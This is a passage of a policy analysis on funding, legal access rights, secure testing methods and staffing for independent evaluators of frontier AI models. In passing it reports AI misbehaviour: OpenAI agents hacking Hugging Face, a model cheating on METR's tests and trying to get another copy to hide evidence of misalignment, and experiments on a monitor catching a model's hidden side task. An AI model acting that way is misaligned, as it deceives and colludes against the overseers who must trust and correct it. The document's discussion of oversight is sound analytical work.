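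Eligibility is a bigger obstacle than waiting time. EU access is free for small AI companies and startups for "innovation purposes", while other industrial users may have to pay. According to Granted AI, scientists at public and private institutions also qualify if their research is publicly funded. A commercial evaluator might therefore qualify as a startup, while a non-profit might first need a public grant. According to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Factories*, users also generally agree to write a report and help publicise their results, which would be difficult for an evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement.

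There is little public sign of frontier evaluators using these schemes. The clearest exception is AISI, which has priority access to British public supercomputers but is part of the government. Safety researchers may well be using NAIRR, since its 2026 meeting had a track for projects on engineering, safety and trustworthy AI. NAIRR's centre also counts interpretability, the study of how models work inside, among the programme's goals.

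### California's unfunded plan

As planned, CalCompute comes closest to what evaluators want. California's SB 53, which also sets disclosure rules for developers, laid out the plan for this public computing cluster. An analysis for the California Legislature describes the cluster's purpose as supporting "AI research and safety testing".

The cluster does not exist yet, so nobody can apply to use it. A 14-member consortium is supposed to deliver a plan by 1 January 2027, but the state cannot form the consortium until legislators provide money. In May 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition was still asking for that money. According to CounselStack, the plan must cover costs, governance and rules for use, which gives evaluators a chance to ask for reserved time before universities and startups take up the cluster's capacity.

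### Which of the three needs public compute meets

Public compute gives evaluators the hardware they need to run open-weight models, if they are in the right country and meet the entry rules. It offers only a little help with querying closed models, through NAIRR's credits, some of which probably come from developers.

Public research compute does not provide the secure hardware needed to hold closed weights. A public supercomputer normally serves hundreds of users, so a developer would be reluctant to put its most valuable secret there. A government could build a separate, secure machine, but it would have no closed models to run until a developer agreed, or was required by law, to supply one for testing.

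More supercomputer time would help university researchers most. It would do little to reduce METR's dependence on OpenAI, because METR needs access to OpenAI's models more than it needs computing time.

### Public money for queries

A government could replace developers' credits by paying for evaluators' queries directly. The $35 million for NAIRR's new centre is $7 million a year, which would instead pay for about 50 evaluations like the one in the budget. Evaluators could spend the money on whichever public models worried them most, without owing the developers any favours.

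One objection is that taxpayers would be paying OpenAI and Anthropic for the chance to find faults in their products. The sums are too small to affect either company's behaviour, and a levy on developers could cover them. Alternatively, a law could require each developer to give a fixed number of queries to a public body, which would distribute them among evaluators. The developer then couldn't choose who received them or cut off a critic.

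Paying customers must still follow the developer's rules. They use the model with its safeguards on, may run into usage limits, and cannot test it before release. A developer may also suspend a customer who keeps asking about pathogens. The public body would have to negotiate exemptions for approved evaluators, who would then again depend partly on the developer's goodwill.

Public money would fund more testing if evaluators shared their full results. Hugging Face points out that developers, academics and auditors often pay separately to run the same tests on the same models, then publish only a final score. A grant could require evaluators to publish full records of their runs, except for dangerous or confidential material. Evaluators could also use optstop, a free tool from AISI that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough. After the theft at METR, any public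 scheme should put a spending limit on every key.

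## Legal rights of access and the protection of secrets

A publicly funded evaluator can pay to query a released model, but it needs the developer's agreement to get the version without safeguards or the company's monitoring records. An insurer can refuse to cover a developer that keeps its evaluator out, but a fund or a donor has nothing to withhold from the developer.

Suppose a fund assigns an evaluator to Developer D for three years and pays all its costs. D can still limit the evaluator to five days with the finished model, over a slow connection, and decline to show how it trained the model. The evaluator will honestly report that it found little. If it complains in public, D can cut that to three days next year. The evaluator's fee is safe, but the quality of its next report depends on D's goodwill as much as before.

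Evaluators' reliance on developers to grant access has already limited independently funded work. When Redwood and METR investigated the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, the scope they agreed with OpenAI excluded the training run. Paying them more would not have changed that, but a legal right of access might have.

### What each level of access can show

Access comes in four broad levels, which support different conclusions:

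| Access | What the evaluator can learn | What it still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Public queries | What an ordinary user can get from the model | Whether safeguards are hiding a dangerous ability |
| A version without safeguards, with its chain of thought | What the model could do if its safeguards failed | Whether it behaves differently when it detects a test |
| Weights and internals | What retraining can bring out, and whether there are signs of deception inside the model | Whether the company follows its own safety rules |
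| Records and staff | Whether the company's account of its practices is true | What the model can do, beyond what the company has measured |

Records and staff come last in the table, but they offer a different kind of access from weights, not simply a deeper one. METR found the weakness in Anthropic's risk report by reading documents, and testing the model would not have revealed it. Brundage and colleagues propose matching access to the level of assurance an audit is meant to give. Their list of non-public information includes model internals, training processes, governance records, staff interviews and how a company divides up its computing power.

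An evaluator with shallow access can prove that a danger exists. If it gets bomb-making instructions from the public version of a model, the safeguards have failed, even if it saw nothing else. Showing that a danger is absent takes much more access. An evaluator that tries 300 times to break a safeguard and always fails can be only about 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%, and a 1% rate would mean 1,000 successes if users made 100,000 similar attempts. After 30,000 failed attempts, the evaluator can be equally confident that the rate is below 0.01%, or ten successes in 100,000. A developer can therefore weaken a reassuring finding just by limiting how fast the evaluator may work.

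### Who can demand access

The Illinois Act and the FRONTIER Act give access rights to evaluators that the developer hires, while the EU AI Act gives them to the European Commission. The FRONTIER column below covers the assessment by a licensed IVO.

| | Illinois Act | FRONTIER Act (bill) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the right | The developer's auditor | The developer's IVO | The Commission, which may appoint experts |
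| What it covers | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Unredacted materials, records, staff, systems and other necessary information | The model, including its weights, source code and hosting infrastructure |
| Security limits the developer may set | Limits on notes and copies, on-site review, confidentiality | Reasonable limits, narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and business information | None that materially impede the evaluation |
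| Who can see the full findings | The auditor and the developer | The IVO, the developer, the Under Secretary and, on request, the US Attorney General | The experts and the Commission |
| Maximum fine for refusing access | None specifically for refusal | $1 million per violation per day | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

None of these laws gives a right of access to an evaluator that nobody has hired or appointed. METR, for example, could not use them to demand access to an OpenAI model on its own initiative.

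The Act passed by the Illinois General Assembly gives auditors access to "materials" but does not mention staff or working systems. An auditor could probably demand the written rules for a company's internal monitoring, but might have to argue for the right to try to defeat the monitor. The bill in the U.S. House explicitly covers access to staff and systems for both of its outside checks, the yearly compliance audit and the IVO's assessment.

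The bill protects the IVO's access better than the auditor's. For the audit, it copies the Illinois list of security measures, including limits on note-taking, and doesn't require those measures to be reasonable. An IVO must also report any material limit on its access, so the Under Secretary would at least learn what the IVO had not seen. The auditor has no such duty and only has to describe the information it reviewed.

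The EU right gives the deepest access to the model. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, the Commission can demand as much access as the developer's employees have, including the ability to inspect and change the state of the system during a test. It can set minimum speeds, which would deal with Developer D's slow connection. It can also make the developer turn off logs that would reveal what the evaluators were doing. That would keep the test questions secret, but the same logs could help the developer spot someone stealing the weights, so the Commission would need its own security measures.

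Article 92 is weaker when an evaluator needs to investigate the developer rather than the model. Before asking for access, the European Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal testing and safeguards, but the article gives evaluators no right to interview staff. The Commission can request documents under a separate article. The American bill would be more useful to an evaluator trying to find out, for example, whether engineers ignored a warning.

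Confidentiality rules could limit the EU right of access in practice. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* page, everyone involved in applying the AI Act must protect trade secrets, including source code. A critique on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that companies can often obstruct access merely by asserting confidentiality, while regulators must show that disclosure is "strictly necessary". The implementing regulation, which came a year later, partly addresses this problem by banning restrictions that materially impede an evaluation. It helps the public less, because the Commission still can't freely publish what it learns.

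The FRONTIER Act's limits on state audit laws also cover access, so states could not newly require developers to give outside auditors of catastrophic risks access to their weights, training data or source code. If an IVO's access rights were too weak, Congress or the Under Secretary would have to strengthen them.

### After a refusal

Illinois fines developers that fail to get an audit, but its list of penalties doesn't mention refusing an auditor's request. The attorney general could argue that an audit without the necessary records was no audit at all. That argument is strong if the auditor saw almost none of the records, but weak if the developer withheld only one in ten.

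The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists failure to provide access as a separate ground for a fine. For a developer with €50 billion in yearly turnover, the maximum is €1.5 billion. If a dollar equaled a euro, a FRONTIER Act fine of $1 million a day would take more than four years to reach that amount. But the US Attorney General could also ask a court to order the developer to open its records, which would be more useful to an evaluator than a fine.

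Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can then cancel or change the fine. By the time this process ends, the developer may have replaced the model. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it sees a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer broke the law. For a company about to launch, a few weeks' delay might be a bigger threat than the fine.

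Developers will probably narrow access more often than they refuse it outright. Under both American texts, they and the evaluators will dispute what is "reasonably necessary", and neither text gives anyone the power to settle the dispute within days. An IVO could refer it to the Attorney General, but it would be reporting its own client. If a regulator could rule on access within a week, the IVO would not have to choose between a lawsuit and a less thorough assessment.

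### The Paris Call and the European code

Voluntary promises let the developer settle these arguments. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Google and Meta did not sign. According to TNW's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate", with no deadlines. A signatory could give an evaluator only two days with a finished model, or decide that testing a particular model was not appropriate, and still say it had kept its promise.

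A voluntary document can be much more specific. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) agree to give enough independent evaluators free access, after release, to:

- the most capable version of the model on the market
- that version's chain of thought, if there is one
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, and its chain of thought if available.

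This covers the first two levels of access. Companies may choose how to provide that access, for example over the internet or on their own premises, and need not provide it for a model that counts as similarly safe to an earlier one. They must also tell the AI Office what access they gave the evaluators who tested the model before release, or have those evaluators tell the office directly. It is better for the evaluators to report directly, since a developer might describe access as "extensive" when its evaluator found it limited.

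The code is voluntary, but it has some legal weight because the Commission must consider the commitments a company made in it when setting a fine under the AI Act. The Paris Call's promise is too vague to be of much use in setting fines.

### Testing without permission

Anyone can test a public model without an invitation, but may break the developer's rules by doing so. Terms of service often forbid trying to get around safeguards, which safety researchers need to do. The developer can close a researcher's account or threaten to sue. A "safe harbour" is a promise or law that protects researchers who act in good faith.

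In the best-known proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues ask developers for a legal commitment not to sue over good-faith research that follows responsible disclosure rules, and a technical commitment not to suspend researchers' accounts for it. To keep criminals from claiming the same protection, an independent body such as a university could approve researchers in advance, and those who lost their accounts could appeal. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) adds standard forms for reporting flaws and a shared system for sending reports to every affected developer.

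The technical promise matters because automated systems can close a researcher's account in seconds, halfway through a study, while few developers would want the publicity of suing a graduate student. A researcher who loses an account may then avoid the riskiest topics, which most need testing.

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that several developers had safe harbour policies for research on ordinary security flaws, such as a bug that exposed customers' data, but that these often didn't clearly cover tests of a model's behaviour. OpenAI extended its protection to some research on model safety after seeing an early draft of their paper. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it is less clear that it covers someone studying whether a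 chatbot gives dangerous medical advice.

The European code goes further for companies that have signed it, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta. European Commission text bars "legal or technical retaliation" against evaluators for their tests or for publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not:

- deliberately disrupt the model's availability without permission
- deliberately misuse confidential user data in breach of EU law
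- deliberately use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public
- use their findings to threaten anyone
- ignore the company's published procedure for disclosing flaws.

These conditions are sensible, but the protection seems to cover only evaluators the company has accepted under its own criteria. An uninvited researcher would still depend on the company's general policy. A legislature could extend the same terms to anyone who meets the five conditions, with a court or regulator deciding disputed cases. The company would keep its defence against real attackers, who would fail at least one condition.

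### Weights, rivals and dangerous findings

Developers have good reasons to limit access, and a law that ignored those reasons would meet justified resistance. How to protect a secret depends on what could go wrong if it got out.

A thief who copies a model's weights has the whole model and can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the copy back. Because every extra copy is another target, the safest arrangement is to keep the weights on the developer's machines and have the evaluator work there.

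Trade secrets can leak without theft. An evaluator that works for two rivals may learn a training method from one and unintentionally hint at it while advising the other. METR's codenames and restricted teams reduce this risk, but they also keep teams from comparing findings. If one developer has fixed a flaw in its monitoring, the team examining its rival may never think to look for the same flaw.

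The EU's implementing regulation has a useful model for sharing secrets between competitors. A developer facing a fine may need to answer evidence that came from another company. The European Commission normally shows the full documents only to named outside lawyers and technical experts, who may not pass them to the developer. Any of them who takes a job with the developer or a competitor during the investigation or the three years after it must promptly tell the Commission. A law on evaluators could copy this duty to report, which would exclude fewer people than a three-year ban on such jobs.

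Some findings are dangerous to publish. If an evaluator finds a prompt that gets pathogen instructions out of a public model, publishing it at once would help criminals, but waiting for a fix gives the developer a way to suppress the result. The European code lets a company delay or block publication for at most 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. It does not name anyone outside the company to decide when that exception applies. A government institute could make that decision well, because it would understand the danger and has less interest than the developer in avoiding embarrassment.

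In Illinois, a developer can impose confidentiality on its auditors, and the Act's whistleblower protections cover employees who handle safety risks but appear to exclude an outside auditor's staff. Members of the public may report serious incidents to the state, but an auditor who found a danger before any incident would have no clear right to warn officials. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would require an IVO to report imminent catastrophic risks to the government.

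### On-site review

In an on-site review, evaluators read documents or test models at the developer's premises, and the material stays there. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information to only part of the audit team, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Companies already show their financial records to financial auditors and possible buyers in similar ways.

The main drawback of on-site evaluation is limited time. The three researchers who investigated OpenAI's rogue agents had six days on its premises and about 1,300 transcripts. To read every transcript themselves, even after dividing them up, each would have had to read about 72 a day, with less than seven minutes for each in an eight-hour day. Evaluators on site may also have to work without their usual software and with the developer's staff nearby.

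Limits on note-taking do more damage, because an auditor who can't copy a document has to describe it from memory, and a second auditor can't check the description. That would make re-checks like those in Gujarat almost impossible. A better rule would let evaluators take full notes but keep them in a locked room or on a secure computer at the developer's office, where a regulator could also read them.

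### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. It could let an evaluator test a model without seeing the weights, and without showing the developer the test questions:

1. The developer and the evaluator inspect and approve the program that will run the test.
2. The chip loads the program and produces a signed record, which both sides use to check that it is the one they approved.
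3. The developer sends in the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions. The program can unlock them only inside the enclave.
4. The program releases only what both sides agreed to release, such as a score.

The method would be especially useful for questions based on classified knowledge of weapons, which a government can't show to a company. The signed record could also include a digital fingerprint of the weights. A regulator could later compare this with the released model to check that the developer had not submitted a safer model for testing.

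OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tested the approach in a small trial with Anthropic and the UK's AISI. The trial used a small, publicly available model, so it is evidence that the steps work together, but not that they would work at the size of a frontier model, which runs across many chips.

An enclave is a reasonable way to repeat a standard test on every new model, but a poor substitute for exploratory work, such as spending three weeks trying to defeat a company's monitoring. A good evaluator who notices something odd in one answer changes the next question, but in an enclave that might mean negotiating a new program or a new kind of output. If only a score comes out, the evaluator may not find out that the model cheated, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. Letting the evaluator read full answers would fix this but could reveal more about the model than the developer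 wants. Both sides must also trust the chip's maker.

### Redaction with an outside check

Redaction protects secrets after the evaluator has seen them, so the evaluator can still work in full depth. But readers have to trust whoever removed the sensitive parts, and they have more reason to if someone outside the company has compared the redacted version with the original.

Illinois has no such check. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted audit report. Officials receive only the developer's redacted version. Yet the Act also exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials might sometimes obtain one. The attorney general could perhaps get one through a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue, which might be in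 the redacted part.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General read an IVO's full report. If either of them or a participating state's attorney general thought a redaction went too far, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to compare the redacted and full versions and rule on the redaction. The bill is less consistent about the yearly compliance audit. One clause lets the Attorney General and the Under Secretary see only a redacted report, while another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

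This check causes delay. The developer has 30 days to publish the IVO's report, and a dispute raised on the day of publication could last another 30. Readers might therefore wait two months to learn what was redacted, and the developer may have released another model by then. The evaluator could shorten the wait by stating in the published report whether the redactions affect its conclusions, as SecureBio already does.

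## Evaluator capacity, expertise and speed

A right of access to models helps only if competent evaluators have time to use it. Every scheme for choosing and paying evaluators draws on the same small group of specialists, and developers now release models so often that several more can come out before an evaluator finishes its first report.

### How many specialists there are

Brundage and colleagues based their January 2026 estimate of a few hundred full-time specialists on public information about the main organisations. They put METR at roughly 21 to 50 people, Apollo Research at 15 to 20 and AISI at more than 100 technical staff, and noted that CAISI had far fewer resources than AISI.

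METR now lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, plus leadership and policy staff, so it is probably still within that range. Together the three organisations account for about 150 people. The others work at smaller evaluators such as SecureBio and at other governments' institutes.

METR publishes fewer model evaluations than it used to. The list in its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* has nine reports from 2025 and only two from 2026. METR has spent much of this year on deeper work, including risk assessments, reviews of Anthropic's reports and attempts to defeat internal monitoring. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with 11 contributors, warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

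### A capacity model

A simple formula gives the work that evaluators would have to do each year:

staff-weeks needed = developers × releases per year × risk areas × staff-weeks per evaluation

Dividing the result by the staff-weeks available shows whether there are enough people. The example below rests on these assumptions:

- There are 300 specialists, who work 45 weeks a year and spend a third of that time evaluating particular models. That makes 4,500 staff-weeks available.
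- Five developers need evaluations in four risk areas: biological weapons, hacking, deception and automated AI research.
- In each area, a quick evaluation takes six staff-weeks and a thorough one takes 20.
- Each developer releases either eight models a year or 30.

A third of staff time seems plausible because a METR job advertisement lists building software, managing projects and writing for different audiences among the duties of evaluation staff. The six staff-weeks match the attempt to defeat OpenAI's monitoring, which took two people three weeks. The 20 staff-weeks would be five people working for four weeks. In 2024, METR designed an example evaluation for a small team to complete within a month, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes autonomy evaluation protocol for AI risks*. The faster release rate is Google's recent rate. Artificial Analysis counted four Google models released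 in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026, or about 30 a year.

| Releases per developer per year | Type of evaluation | Staff-weeks needed | Share of available time | Share if rules exclude half the specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Quick | 960 | 21% | 43% |
| 8 | Thorough | 3,200 | 71% | 142% |
| 30 | Quick | 3,600 | 80% | 160% |
| 30 | Thorough | 12,000 | 267% | 533% |

The last column shows the effect of a strict rule against people with recent ties to developers. It assumes the rule would exclude half of specialists, which is a guess because nobody has counted how many have such ties. If the guess is about right, the rule would leave too few people in the two middle rows, where the system would otherwise be workable. It would not change the result in the first row, which would still have enough people, or in the last, which has too few even without the rule.

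Yearly averages also hide the busiest weeks. Thorough evaluations of Google's four models would have required 320 staff-weeks of work within seven weeks, or about 46 people working full time. That is nearly twice METR's technical staff, and it covers only one developer. Evaluators also specialize, so a biologist with a free month can't take over a hacking test.

However, few developers release 30 truly new models a year. Many releases are smaller, cheaper or slightly improved versions. Suppose one release in eight gets a thorough evaluation and the others get a check that takes one staff-week per risk area. At the faster release rate, this would take 2,025 staff-weeks, or 45% of the available time. If half the specialists were excluded, it would take 90% of the remaining time.

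METR (2024) proposed a similar two-stage approach, in which the first evaluation uses a cautious threshold and a model that reaches it often triggers a pause for better tests. The evaluator or a regulator should decide which releases need the thorough evaluation, because a developer in a hurry has a reason to call its new model a minor update.

### Delays under four arrangements

Evaluators already have to work quickly. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators often get only days to test a model and rarely more than a few weeks, whereas certifying an aircraft takes months. They lose some of that time to low usage limits, software faults that appear only after hours of testing, and developers who change the model partway through.

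How much time an independent scheme would add depends on how often someone has to choose a new evaluator. Suppose it takes one week to choose an evaluator and check for conflicts of interest, two to agree a contract and security arrangements, four to learn the developer's systems and three to do the testing.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Time to evaluate each release |
|---|---|---|
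| Standing contract | Developer | 3 weeks |
| Lottery at each release | Third party | 10 weeks |
| Evaluator assigned for three years | Third party | 10 weeks for the first, then 3 |
| Continuous monitoring | Either | About 1 week |

Continuous monitoring is quickest because the evaluator has already tested earlier versions during training and only has to check the final one. Choosing an evaluator by lottery at each release is by far the slowest. Waiting for the results would have delayed each of Google's four model launches by more than two months. If Google had launched without waiting, the report on the first model would have arrived three weeks after it released the fourth.

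The table also shows that third-party selection doesn't have to be slow. After the first release, an evaluator assigned for three years is as fast as one on a standing contract. The delay comes from starting again with a new evaluator for each release.

Outside review can take weeks when it starts after a developer has written its own report, as recent reviews by METR show. METR (2026) took 29 days to publish a review of a sabotage report that Anthropic had dated 11 February. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of a report from August. The reviewers called it relatively lightweight because they had worked only from Anthropic's document.

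The most worrying delay was in the review of another part of the same August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July, and an early warning is much less useful if it takes that long to confirm.

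Putting evaluators inside the company can shorten the wait for their findings. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Three weeks after the announcement, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covered conditions from just the month before. But Anthropic had chosen the evaluator, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

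### Independence without a queue

The best arrangement is probably for a fund or regulator to assign each developer an evaluator for three years, with some of the evaluator's staff working inside the company to monitor continuously. This would prevent developers from choosing their own evaluators and avoid the ten-week restart.

It would also make the workload steadier, because six people at each of five developers would work 1,350 staff-weeks a year however many models the developers released. But METR's team does not cover every risk. Adding four specialists in areas such as biology and hacking would bring each team to ten people and the total to 2,250 staff-weeks. That is half the staff time available in the model, or all of it if half the specialists are excluded.

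Most releases would not need to wait for a full report. The assigned evaluator could do its one-week check and ask for a delay only if the model crossed an agreed threshold. A second evaluator, chosen by lottery, could repeat a sample of the work after release, when a ten-week process would not cause delays.

Some parts of a company change too slowly to need checking at every release. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining governance and safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing releases and incidents as they happen, and using automated monitoring for a model's day-to-day behaviour. A certificate would lapse if the conditions it was based on changed. This would save evaluators a good deal of work, because they would not have to interview a developer's security managers again for every new model.

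### Academics and subcontractors

Universities are the most obvious source of new evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with a basic level and specialist qualifications. They also propose extra training for professors, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students, many of whom already have the technical skills. If 200 academics each gave six weeks a year, they would add 1,200 staff-weeks, more than a quarter of the supply in the model.

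Academics could also make the field less dependent on people from a few companies. All eight founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum are in the United States or the United Kingdom, and Adan and colleagues cite surveys that found auditing concentrated in well-resourced places. A researcher in Nairobi or Seoul is less likely to have worked for a frontier developer or to live with someone who works for one. But graduate students anywhere may hope to work for a frontier developer, so the conflict-of-interest rules would also have to cover job applications.

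Adding more evaluators may not help with the hardest work. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that good evaluators need deep knowledge of a subject, sound judgment, familiarity with how AI fails and skill in designing tests, and that few people have all four. On this view, 10,000 less expert evaluators could not replace 100 highly expert ones, because most of their questions would be too easy to tell the best models apart. The argument is based on how expertise develops, not on a count of actual evaluators, and it concerns writing difficult test questions. Running established tests, reading logs and comparing a company's records with its claims require more common skills.

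Evaluators can therefore divide the work. Brundage and colleagues recommend that a lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit and hire specialists for the parts it can't do. For example, a large professional services firm could team up with a small AI evaluator. Anthropic already uses the consulting company Accenture as an evaluator alongside METR and SecureBio, though nothing in its announcement suggests that any of them leads the others.

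Subcontracting also makes strict rules more practical. If the ban on recent ties covered only lead evaluators, a system with one lead for each of four risk areas at each of five developers would need 20 people without ties. Even if half of the 300 specialists were ineligible, 150 would remain. The others could still do narrow technical jobs and disclose their ties. Nobody may feel responsible for problems that span several of those jobs, such as a weakness that is partly about security and partly about deception, so looking for them would have to be the lead evaluator's job.

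### Phasing in legal duties

A law that requires more evaluations than evaluators can do properly encourages bad ones. Brundage and colleagues think evaluators could probably provide basic audits across the whole industry, but could not immediately meet demand if every developer wanted the most rigorous kind. They want funders to pay for regular public reports on the amount and quality of auditing capacity, so that lawmakers can set realistic requirements.

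A law could at first require a quick evaluation of every major release and a thorough one of the two or three most capable models, then extend the thorough evaluations each year. In the staffing model, thorough evaluations of three AI models in all four risk areas would take only 240 staff-weeks.

The timetable should be in the law from the start. Evaluators will hire and train people for work they know is coming in 2029, but probably not for work that a regulator might require once enough evaluators exist. The FRONTIER Act's IVO requirement has this problem, because it takes effect only after someone has obtained a licence. But a fixed date with no allowance for shortages could produce rushed audits. A fixed date with a limited power to postpone it, and a duty to publish the reasons, would avoid the worst of both problems.

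### AI agents as evaluators

AI agents can already do some of an evaluator's work, such as writing tests, running them and reading thousands of transcripts. If agents reduced a thorough evaluation from 20 staff-weeks to five, evaluating all 30 releases from each developer would take 3,000 staff-weeks, or two-thirds of the staff time available, instead of 12,000. No training programme could add as much capacity within a year or two.

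The saving may be smaller in practice, because agents speed up collecting results more than interpreting them. In METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, people still had to decide how to score the cheating.

The choice of model for the agents also matters. In an experiment that METR (2026) describes, one model worked on an ordinary task and a hidden side task while a second model reviewed its actions and tried to catch it. The second model's success rate depended on the relative strength of the two models. An evaluator therefore has reason to want the strongest checking model it can get, which may well be the model it is testing or a closely related one from the same developer.

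An evaluator that used a developer's own model to test that model would depend on the developer in a new way. Two copies of a model are likely to miss the same faults, and one may even help the other hide them. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misalignment. The developer could also restrict the evaluator's agents after a critical report, or see the test questions as they passed through its servers. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to look at evaluation data or train on it without the auditor's consent.

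Each alternative has a drawback:

- A rival developer's model would not share all the same faults, but the evaluator would be sending one company's secrets to its competitor.
- An open-weight model on the evaluator's own computers would keep the secrets safe, but it would usually be weaker than the model under test.

A sensible evaluator might use a rival developer's model for public material and an open-weight model for confidential material, and have people check a random sample of the work from both. As with attempts to break a safeguard, 300 checks that found no errors could rule out only an error rate above about 1%, so people would also have to search deliberately for rarer dangers.

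### Experts with ties and novices without them

Strict independence rules could make evaluations worse for several years by excluding people who learned their skills at a developer. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports this defence from AI companies and safety officials, who say the field has always been small and close-knit. It also describes ties that worry critics. An Anthropic employee recently left to join METR, and a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face hack is married to someone who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation.

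SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because METR has too few staff. He adds that METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic if it had to meet the legal standard of independence for accountants. He means this as a criticism of METR, but it also shows that the strict standard could exclude evaluators with useful expertise. An independent newcomer might have approved the Anthropic risk report that METR criticised in May.

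The trade-off between expertise and independence depends on how much experts with ties to a developer leave out of their reports. Suppose such an expert would find 80% of the developer's serious flaws, and a novice without ties would find 40% and report all of them. The novice would be more useful only if the expert hid more than half of what they found. Nobody has measured how much AI evaluators hold back, but if it is much less than half, excluding the experts would be a mistake. In Gujarat, where auditors were making up readings, a novice who took real measurements would have been a big improvement.

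The reply is that evaluators are scarce partly because so little has been paid for their work. That has started to change. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which would pay for about 60 people for three years at $400,000 per person per year. Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation* reports that Vals AI, a company that tests how well models do professional tasks, tripled its team in six months as its revenue grew. This is good evidence that demand attracts evaluators, but not that it attracts experts on pathogens or deception.

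Koivula and Tlaie want trusted institutions for AI to exist before the first disaster, modeled on TÜV, the German inspection associations that date from the age of steam boilers. If lawmakers wait for enough independent evaluators before requiring independence, people with ties to AI developers will have less reason to give them up.

Many of the new hires will come from developers, so the supply of experts may grow faster than the supply of experts without ties. But someone who leaves a developer and sells their shares in December 2026 will have been independent for a year when the Illinois audits begin in 2028. A legislature could apply strict rules to lead evaluators now and announce that the rules will cover whole teams from 2029. Specialists would then have two years to choose between keeping their shares and working as evaluators, and funders would have the same period to train replacements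 for those who keep their shares.
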